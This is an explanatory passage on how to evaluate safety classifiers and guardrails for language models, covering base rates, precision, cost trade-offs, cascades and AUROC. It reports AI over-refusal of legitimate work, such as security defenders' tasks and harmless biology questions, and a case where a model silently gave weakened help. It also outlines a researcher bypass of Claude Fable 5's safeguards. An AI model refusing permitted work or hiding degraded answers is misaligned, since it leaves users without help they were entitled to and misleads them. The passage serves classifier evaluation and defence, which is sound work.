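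Operators rarely know their own base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. This figure is for malicious user queries, and the paper uses it as the closest available proxy. At that rate, Classifier A's precision would be 80%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks fall to 0.1%, the defence needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to keep roughly the same precision.

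Benchmark precision therefore doesn't carry over to deployment. An operator choosing a classifier should ask for its false-positive rate on real traffic, then calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

### Bounding false alarms without labels

Measuring a false-positive rate directly requires prompts that someone has labelled as benign, which is slow work on real traffic. Counting flags is much easier. The share of all prompts that a classifier flags has two parts:

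$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

The flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, so the number of false alarms per prompt can't exceed it. A classifier that flags 0.1% of traffic raises at most one false alarm per thousand prompts, even if every flag is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues set a classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so they could apply this limit without knowing which conversations were harmful. The same reasoning applies to the production refusal rates that Anthropic publishes.

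The flag rate is also an upper bound on the false-positive rate, provided the classifier flags harmful prompts at a rate at least as high as benign ones. The bound is tight when harmful prompts are rare. At one harmful prompt in a thousand, Classifier A flags 2.09% of traffic, and false alarms account for 2.00 percentage points of that. At one in ten, it flags 10.8%, and false alarms account for 1.8 points.

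Reviewers can better estimate the share of flags that are false alarms by labelling a random sample of flagged prompts. If 30 of 200 sampled prompts are harmful, precision is about 15%, and about 85% of flags are false alarms. Recall is still unknown, because nobody has looked at the prompts that passed. A low flag rate doesn't show that a classifier catches harmful prompts, since one that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero.

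### Ordinary and hard benign prompts

The false-positive rate depends heavily on which benign prompts the evaluator chooses. Most requests in ordinary chat look nothing like an attack. Hard benign prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, resemble harmful ones in vocabulary or subject. XSTest includes such prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 of them.

Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on both kinds of prompt. The worst false-positive rate was 8.3% on 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 22.1%, for a different guardrail, on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench. The gap was wider in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence called ReFuse. A system using ReFuse refused 0.74% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding questions but 15.56% of XSTest prompts. The model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts without any defence, so ReFuse added only about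 3 points. Evaluators who measure a whole system's refusals need that baseline before they attribute the refusals to the classifier.

PHTest is another set of harmless prompts with alarming cues. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran 13 guards on it, including their own LLaDA-Guard, all at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows results for seven of these guards, along with their average F1 on six other benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe items.

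| Guard | False positives on PHTest | Average F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 0.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 0.76 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 0.83 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 0.85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 0.70 |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have nearly the same F1, but WildGuard blocks almost twice as many of these harmless prompts. ShieldGemma's low false-positive rate doesn't show that it classifies well, because it also misses most of the harmful items at this threshold. A false-positive rate is only informative alongside the recall at the same threshold.

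A guard can have a low false-positive rate on hard benign prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its guard, Arbiter, along with an F1 of 0.96. But results vary greatly between guards. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested 35 openly released guards on 44 datasets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* and found a median false-positive rate of 10.0% on XSTest. Their own guard, a small model for Russian and English, had a rate of 35.6%.

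Across all the datasets, HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a false-positive rate of 26.8% and a miss rate of 15.6%. The medians for the 35 guards were 22.7% and 22.2%, so it misses less harmful content than the typical guard but flags more benign content. The pooled 26.8% is hard to interpret because it averages very different test sets. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of benign Russian requests in a set that its team built and used during development, but 60.7% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, where the median was 58.3%. On one set of Russian replies, the median false-positive rate was 90.5%. When most guards flag nearly everything labeled benign in a dataset, the labels may reflect a different policy from the one the guards apply.

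Benign text can also resemble an attack in its form. Some attackers disguise requests by typing them in the wrong keyboard layout, which ordinary Russian speakers do by accident. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of a set of benign requests as written and 26.2% of them after they were converted to the wrong layout. Oblakov and colleagues also kept one test set aside until the guard was finished. It included 71 safe replies to jailbreak attempts, mostly refusals or harmless continuations of a role-play. The guard flagged 40 of them (56%), compared with 4.3% of safe replies in the Russian development set. The sample is small, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is still 45%.

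### Combining the two rates

Neither ordinary chat nor a hard benign set gives the false-positive rate for a particular service. If $h$ is the share of benign traffic that is hard, then

$$f = (1-h)\,f_{\text{ordinary}} + h\,f_{\text{hard}}$$

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary benign prompts and 20% of hard benign prompts. In a general chatbot where 1% of benign prompts are hard, the overall false positive rate is 0.3%, and two-thirds of the false positives come from that 1%. In a tool for security professionals where 30% of benign prompts are hard, the overall false positive rate is 6.1%. If recall is 90% and one prompt in a thousand is harmful, precision is 23% in the chatbot and 1.5% in the security tool.

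One of Abbasi and colleagues' agent detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard ones. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The researchers also tested the AlignmentCheck monitor, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its model, on two benchmarks. It caught 87% of attacks on one and 88% on the other, but its false-positive rates were 31.3% and 3.8%. Because of that difference, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 5.4% on the first benchmark and 32% on the second.

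Test designers can count errors on prompts chosen to provoke false alarms separately from errors on random traffic, as Kramár and colleagues did when they evaluated their probes for Gemini. *Evaluating Deception* suggests pairing every attack scenario with a benign one that has similar surface features, to test whether a detector responds to more than those features. Because such pairs make up so little of real traffic, the paper bases precision on the deployment's own benign traffic.

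### Legitimate users whose work looks like an attack

People who defend computer systems send many hard benign prompts. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 real interactions between defenders and language models. Scale, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, ran the study using prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts outright.

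| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when prompts were rewritten to remove those explanations.

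These figures describe the models' own refusals, so they can't serve as any classifier's false-positive rate. They also treat every request as one that should be answered, although some flags on requests like these would be correct under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5. The study is still useful for planning a classifier test because it shows how much over-blocking can vary by task, from none of the log analysis requests to nearly half of the system hardening requests. An operator who looked only at the average, or tested only one of these tasks, would miss that variation.

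### Screening in two stages

Low precision is acceptable in a classifier whose flags only trigger a second check. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and a fast first stage flags 98% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones. It passes 980 harmful and 49,950 benign prompts to a slower second stage, so its precision is 1.9%. That would be intolerable if every flagged prompt were blocked, but here the first stage has cut the second stage's traffic by 95% and raised the harmful share from 0.1% to 1.9%.

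Suppose the second stage flags 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones. If the two stages make errors independently, their rates multiply, as *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out for cascades in general. Combined recall is $0.98 \times 0.95$, or 93.1%, and the combined false-positive rate is $0.05 \times 0.01$, or 0.05%.

| Arrangement | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
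| First stage alone | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Second stage alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Both, independent errors | 931 | 500 | 65% |
| Both, overlapping false alarms | 931 | 9,990 | 8.5% |

In the last row, the first stage passes on every benign prompt that the second stage would wrongly flag. The cascade then has as many false alarms as the second stage alone, and its only benefit is that the second stage runs on fewer prompts. Some overlap is likely in practice, because hard benign prompts can fool both stages. If the second stage repeats every mistake of the first, it adds nothing. *Agentic Security* warns that two checks built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends a second stage that uses a different provider or a different kind of evidence.

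The second stage can't recover a harmful prompt that the first stage lets through, so operators set the first threshold low. In one of Anthropic's cascades, about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds on a probe's score. A language model judges only the prompts that score between them, and the probe alone decides the clearer cases. The probe's false alarms above the upper threshold get no further check, so they all remain false alarms of the whole system.

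To find out how much a cascade helps, testers need to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on the benign prompts that the first stage passes to it. In the example, that rate is 1% if the two stages' errors are independent and 20% if they overlap completely, even though the second stage's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is 1% in both cases.

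## Why is recall weighted heavily, and how heavily should it be?

When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, about 22 of every 23 prompts that Classifier A flags come from legitimate users. Many developers would still rather have a classifier that flags more, because a missed prompt can contribute to severe, irreversible harm, while a false alarm usually leaves one person without an answer. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) prefer the most sensitive of their seven classifiers for safety-critical systems, where they expect missed harmful prompts to have serious consequences. Anthropic similarly said it blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

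This argument shows which way to lean but not how far. Taken without limit, it recommends blocking everything. Ahmed and colleagues rank guards partly by a score that divides recall by a measure of delay:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100 \times \text{recall}}{\log_2(\text{delay in milliseconds} + 1)}$$

The score does not count false alarms, so a program that flagged every prompt within one millisecond would score 100. The best real classifier in the comparison scored 16.79. It wrongly flags 5.4% of benign prompts, which Ahmed and colleagues report separately.

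### Putting a cost on each error

Let $c_{\text{miss}}$ be the average cost of letting a harmful prompt through and $c_{\text{false}}$ the average cost of flagging a benign one. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$\text{expected cost per prompt} = \pi(1-r)\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)f\,c_{\text{false}}$$

The formula assigns no penalty to correct decisions. Only the ratio of the penalties for a missed harmful prompt and a false alarm matters when comparing classifiers, so it is convenient to set the penalty for a false alarm to 1.

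An imaginary Classifier B has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 8%, compared with 90% and 2% for Classifier A. The table shows the total cost of each classifier, and of two cruder options, over a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | No classifier | Classifier A | Classifier B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 20,980 | 80,220 | 999,000 |
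| 100 | 100,000 | 29,980 | 82,920 | 999,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 119,980 | 109,920 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,019,980 | 379,920 | 999,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,019,980 | 3,079,920 | 999,000 |

If a miss is less than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator does best with no classifier. Classifier A is best when the ratio is between about 22 and 856, and Classifier B is best between 856 and about 30,600. Above that, blocking everything is best. This would make no sense for a whole service, but an operator can do it for a single topic, and Anthropic came close with biology.

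The figure of 856 comes from comparing the two classifiers directly. B catches 70 more harmful prompts than A and raises 59,940 more false alarms, or about 856 for each extra catch. In general, B is better only if

$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false}}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{f_B - f_A}{r_B - r_A}$$

The left-hand side is harder to estimate. It depends on the average harm from a miss, and most misses probably do little harm. The model may refuse anyway, the person may only be curious, or the answer may be easy to find elsewhere. But suppose one miss in 100,000 contributes to a disaster as bad as 100 million false alarms. That adds the equivalent of 1,000 false alarms to the average harm from a miss. If the chance is one in 10 million, it adds only 10. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but to choose between A and B at this base rate, we only need to judge whether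 the ratio is above or below 856.

The harm from a false alarm is also an average, and some false alarms do more harm than one lost answer. They repeatedly affect the same people, such as the network defenders in Campbell's study, and a defender who loses help during an attack may lose much more than time.

### When to flag a single prompt

The same two costs determine the threshold. Suppose a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$. Flagging is cheaper when the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to

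$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed harmful prompt and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag prompts that are more likely harmful than not. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the operator should flag any prompt with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 1% of the prompts given a 1% probability of being harmful are harmful. A classifier's raw scores may be far from calibrated on real traffic, especially if harmful prompts were much more common in its training data.

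Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifiers on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts and set a default threshold of 0.25. If the scores are calibrated for that even mix, using this threshold on traffic with the same mix means weighting a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. When only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a prompt that scores 0.25 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being harmful, so keeping the threshold means weighting a miss about 3,000 times as heavily, even though nobody chose that ratio. To correct a score, the operator can convert it to odds, multiply by the real odds of harm, here 1:999, and convert the result back to a probability before applying a threshold.

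### The exchange rate inside F-beta

Researchers who want to favour recall can use F-beta, a generalisation of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives F1. Setting it to 2 gives F2, in which a false negative has four times the weight of a false positive in the denominator. However, the scores for A and B show that one false negative does not have the same effect on F2 as four false positives.

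| Harmful share | Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | F1 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 1 in 2 | F2 | 0.915 | 0.960 |
| 1 in 1,000 | F1 | 0.082 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 1,000 | F2 | 0.181 | 0.057 |

B does better on both measures when half the prompts are harmful, but worse on both when one in a thousand is. On a balanced set of 2,000 prompts, B catches 70 more harmful prompts and raises only 60 more false alarms.

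Some algebra gives the number of extra false alarms that F-beta accepts for one more catch. If a classifier has a score of $F$, a rival that catches more harmful prompts from the same traffic scores higher only if its extra false alarms per extra catch number fewer than

$$\frac{1+\beta^2}{F} - 1$$

With F2 and Classifier A, the exchange rate is 4.5 on the balanced set and 27 when one prompt in a thousand is harmful. It therefore depends on the base rate and the classifier's score, neither of which measures how bad a miss is. At one in a thousand, $\beta$ would have to exceed 27 for Classifier B to rank above Classifier A.

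At that base rate, an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms should choose B, although F2 computed on real traffic favours A. If the operator instead equates a miss with 100 false alarms, A is the better choice, but F2 computed on a balanced benchmark favours B. Operators can avoid both mistakes by stating how many false alarms they consider as bad as one miss, then using that ratio to weight each classifier's expected misses and false alarms.

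### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. They sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

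Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In terms of the threshold rule, it lowered the probability of harm at which it would flag a request.

Anthropic conceded in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions and includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over people who do very different work, and a biologist could expect most technical questions to trigger a switch to Opus.

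Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Even Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). False alarms also had a commercial cost. The company founder Joseph Perla said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

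Anthropic's best defence of its overly broad biology classifier was that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a stronger argument than a general appeal to catastrophe because it compares the false alarms with the access users would otherwise have lost. It justifies a wide safety margin at launch, but it gets weaker the longer the margin stays wide.

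Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that its safeguards missed. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

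Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass because every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It considered the behaviour a borderline case inside the safety margin. On that account, the miss did almost no harm to the public, but Anthropic's users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. An operator may therefore weigh misses more heavily than their direct harm would justify, because governments and customers can react to a bypass before anyone has agreed on its severity. A wide margin adds to this risk because outsiders expect the classifier to block more requests.

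In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99% is recall on a single technique, and the announcement gives no figure for the added false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how many more legitimate requests the new classifier flags for each additional harmful request it blocks.

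Anthropic then began to narrow what it blocked. Its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and was meant to let Fable 5 answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and basic biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report its miss rate.

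Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from the policy change that allowed vulnerability discovery. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards equally robust, but the drop in flags isn't enough to confirm that. If they are, many of the false alarms at launch came from an imprecise classifier and could have been avoided without lowering recall.

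### Responses milder than a refusal

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less harmful, which seems to justify a lower threshold. But rerouting may also reduce the benefit of a correct flag, since the weaker model might give an attacker some help.

Let $w$ be the cost of rerouting a benign request and $m$ the harm that remains when the weaker model handles a harmful one. Rerouting is cheaper than letting the original model answer when

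$$p > \frac{w}{w + c_{\text{miss}} - m}$$

Suppose a missed harmful prompt does 1,000 units of harm and refusing a benign one does 1. If the operator refuses flagged prompts outright, and a correct refusal prevents all the harm, it should flag any prompt with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Now suppose the operator reroutes flagged prompts to a weaker model instead, which does only 0.2 units of harm to a legitimate user. If the weaker model gives attackers nothing useful, the threshold falls to 0.02%, so the operator should flag more. If the weaker model still leaves 900 units of harm, the threshold rises to 0.2%. The operator should then flag less than with refusals, because rerouting keeps 20% of the harm to legitimate users but only 10% of the protection.

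Anthropic's choice of Opus 5 for biology fits the favourable case, because Anthropic judges that model less able to help a malicious user. The bypass Amazon found fits less well, because Fable 5's new classifier sent requests using it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could produce the same exploit demonstration. Rerouting those requests prevented very little unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them.

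A weakened answer can harm users more than a refusal if they don't know it was weakened, because they may rely on it instead of trying another tool. At launch, Fable 5 silently gave weaker help with building advanced AI models, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman reported. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the intervention visible.

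### When precision should lead

Banning an account ends all of its owner's legitimate use of the service. If a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving an abusive account open, the threshold rule requires a 95% probability of abuse before a ban. When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a single flag from Classifier A gives a probability of 4.3%. Requiring several flags only partly solves this, because a security researcher whose ordinary work resembles an attack can trigger the classifier every day.

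Limited review staff can also make a high-recall classifier the worse choice. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and its reviewers can check 500 flags. If they choose 500 at random, they will find about 22 harmful prompts from Classifier A's 20,880 flags, but only about 6 from Classifier B's 80,890. Checking the highest-scoring flags first could improve both results, and the useful measure is then precision among the 500 prompts checked.

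Ahmed and colleagues suggest sending predictions near the threshold to human reviewers or a slower language model. On a busy service, people could review only the predictions very close to the threshold, so the language model would have to review most of the others.

Precision should also take priority over recall when the harm is minor. If the classifier detects insults or crude jokes, a miss may be only twice as bad as wrongly blocking someone, and the threshold rule gives a threshold of 33%. If missing a request for instructions to build a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 0.1%. A service that screens for both needs a separate threshold for each, because a single threshold would either block a lot of harmless conversation or let through the requests the operator most wants to stop.

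## Which summary should be reported: F1, area under the curve, or recall at a fixed false-positive rate?

An operator who has chosen a threshold can describe a classifier by its recall and false-positive rate at that threshold. Researchers comparing many classifiers usually want a single number for each. They mostly use accuracy, F1, the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve, or recall at a fixed false-positive rate. These measures can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders.

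### Accuracy and F1

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, where its share was above 50%. Flores and colleagues show that choosing a classifier by accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. When one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, while Classifier A is 98.0% accurate.

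The open-source tool garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, uses F1 to grade its detectors, although these check a model's replies rather than users' prompts. Its *Detector Quality Metrics* rates a detector "Excellent" for an F1 above 0.8, "Good" above 0.6, "Moderate" above 0.4, "Poor" above 0.2 and "Critical" at 0.2 or below. garak uses F1 because a detector can have high precision while missing most failures, or high recall while raising too many false alarms.

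These tiers depend heavily on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. Classifier A would be "Excellent" on a balanced set, with an F1 of 0.94, and "Critical" when one prompt in a thousand is harmful, with an F1 of 0.08. A program that flags everything would be "Good" on a balanced set and "Excellent" once more than two-thirds of the prompts are harmful. garak publishes confidence intervals for some scores, but it calculates them by resampling the test data with the same share of failures, so they don't show how much the grade would change with a different mix of prompts.

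Published results for guards show the same problem. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* cites an F1 of 0.96 for AprielGuard on a jailbreak test set where it flagged 31% of benign prompts. About 91% of that set is harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 0.95. One version of the paper's own guard, Arbiter, has an F1 of 0.82 on a dataset where it flags 38% of benign prompts, but only 0.69 on another where it flags 5%. Its recall is similar on both, and its F1 is lower on the second mainly because only about 7% of the prompts there are harmful, compared with about 54% on the first.

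### Area under the ROC curve

AUROC avoids this dependence on the mix. To calculate it, an evaluator tries every possible threshold and plots recall against the false-positive rate. The result is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve, and AUROC is the area under it. If $r(f)$ is the recall at false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df$$

AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. An operator who can tolerate a rate of at most 1% uses only the leftmost hundredth of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area.

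Suppose Classifier C scores 5% of benign prompts higher than every harmful prompt and the other 95% lower. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, is 0.95. Suppose Classifier D scores 80% of harmful prompts higher than every benign prompt, and the rest are scattered at random among the benign ones. Its AUROC is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 0.90.

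| Measure | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 0% | 80% |
| Recall at 6% false positives | 100% | 81% |

C has the better AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it detects no harmful prompts. It is the better classifier only if the operator is willing to flag more than 5% of benign prompts.

Real detectors can behave like this. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Meta's jailbreak detector on a private set of English prompts from sources outside the detector's training data.

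| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.980 | 97.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% |

The detector with the lowest AUROC has the highest recall. PromptGuard 1 tried to catch both explicit jailbreak techniques and broader attempts to redirect a model. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that including the broader attempts led to too many false positives, so they limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit techniques.

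A small change in the threshold can greatly change recall. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK, a detector that reads a model's activations, on twelve families of jailbreak. On Meta's Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family, which appends machine-generated text to a request. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The paper tested four detectors that read a model's internals, and none averaged more than 41.6% recall across the twelve families at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Karne's monitors also had good AUROCs but low recall on the requests a model would answer.

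### Area under the precision-recall curve

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) gives much more weight to false alarms among the highest-scoring prompts than the area under the ROC curve does. It ranks C and D as an operator with a strict limit on false alarms would.

| Share of harmful prompts | AUPRC, Classifier C | AUPRC, Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

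However, AUPRC depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set because precision does. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC equal to that share, so 0.90 is excellent on a set where 1% of prompts are harmful and worse than chance on one where 95% are. Fomin calculated both areas for a probe on six mixed datasets. The probe's lowest AUROC, 0.655, was on a dataset that is 95% malicious, but its lowest average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, was on one that is 40% malicious. AUPRC is most useful when the test set has about the same share of harmful prompts as real traffic, but such test sets are rare. Even then, AUPRC averages over many thresholds, and the operator will use only one.

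### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The alternative is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports recall at four false-positive rates for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an application passes to a model, such as a web page. The paper compares its own detector, also called PromptShield, with several existing ones on about 24,000 examples. The last four columns of the table show recall at each rate.

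| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false-positive rates, although PromptGuard has higher recall at 0.1%. Recall at a single fixed rate can mislead, just as AUROC can. Reporting recall at several rates shows when the ranking changes between them.

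Recall at low false-positive rates also shows improvements that barely change AUROC. When Jacob and colleagues increased PromptShield's training data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, its AUROC rose from 0.981 to 0.998, while its recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 28% to 65%.

The fixed false-positive rate should suit the traffic, and 1% is often too lenient. If one input in a thousand were an attack, PromptShield's precision would be 8.7% at a rate of 1% and 49% at 0.05%.

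Recall at a fixed false-positive rate still depends on which attacks and benign prompts the test contains. Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% recall for PromptGuard at a 1% false-positive rate, but they say Meta reported 71% at the same rate in its own evaluation. A recall figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes the attacks and benign prompts used.

### Comparing ready-made detectors

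Fomin compared a probe on Llama 3.1's activations with three ready-made detectors: PromptGuard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama 3.1 itself, prompted to act as a judge. Fomin tested the probe only on datasets left out of its training, and the table gives its results at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Prompts flagged | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Prompted Llama | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
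| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Injections hidden in other text | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Benign prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

No detector leads in every row, partly because they have different purposes. Llama Guard detects harmful content. PromptGuard 2 detects jailbreak techniques, so it isn't designed to flag a direct request for something dangerous.

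The probe appears best at catching jailbreaks, but it flags 17 times as many benign prompts as PromptGuard 2. Fomin therefore reset the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate matched each competing detector's.

| Rival and its false-positive rate | Jailbreaks: rival | Jailbreaks: probe | Hidden injections: rival | Hidden injections: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 0.4% | 48.5% | 20.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
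| Llama Guard 3, 3.0% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Prompted Llama, 4.4% | 60.0% | 62.7% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

At matched rates, PromptGuard 2 catches more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. It also catches more hidden injections, although Fomin reports that the probe beats all three rivals on them. The probe still beats Llama Guard on both kinds of attack.

Fomin also tested two specialised injection detectors. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts and caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, but it caught only 8% of hidden injections and none of the plain harmful requests. Someone who saw only the recall figures would choose Deepset's, which caught 99.8% of the harmful requests and nearly all the hidden injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. A flag from Deepset's detector therefore gives an operator almost no information about whether a prompt is a plain harmful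 request or a benign one, because it multiplies the odds of harm by only about 1.2.

The prompted judge's results depended on its instructions. On hidden injections, it had 11% recall and a 1.4% false-positive rate with plain instructions. Naming the attack in the instructions raised recall to 23.5% and cut the false-positive rate to 0.5%, a clear improvement. Adding three examples raised recall to 46% but raised the false-positive rate to 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised recall to 93%, but the false-positive rate reached 18.9%, and the judge flagged 91% of the benign emails in one dataset. Most of the rise in recall from 11% to 93% can't count as improvement, because the judge also flagged more benign text.

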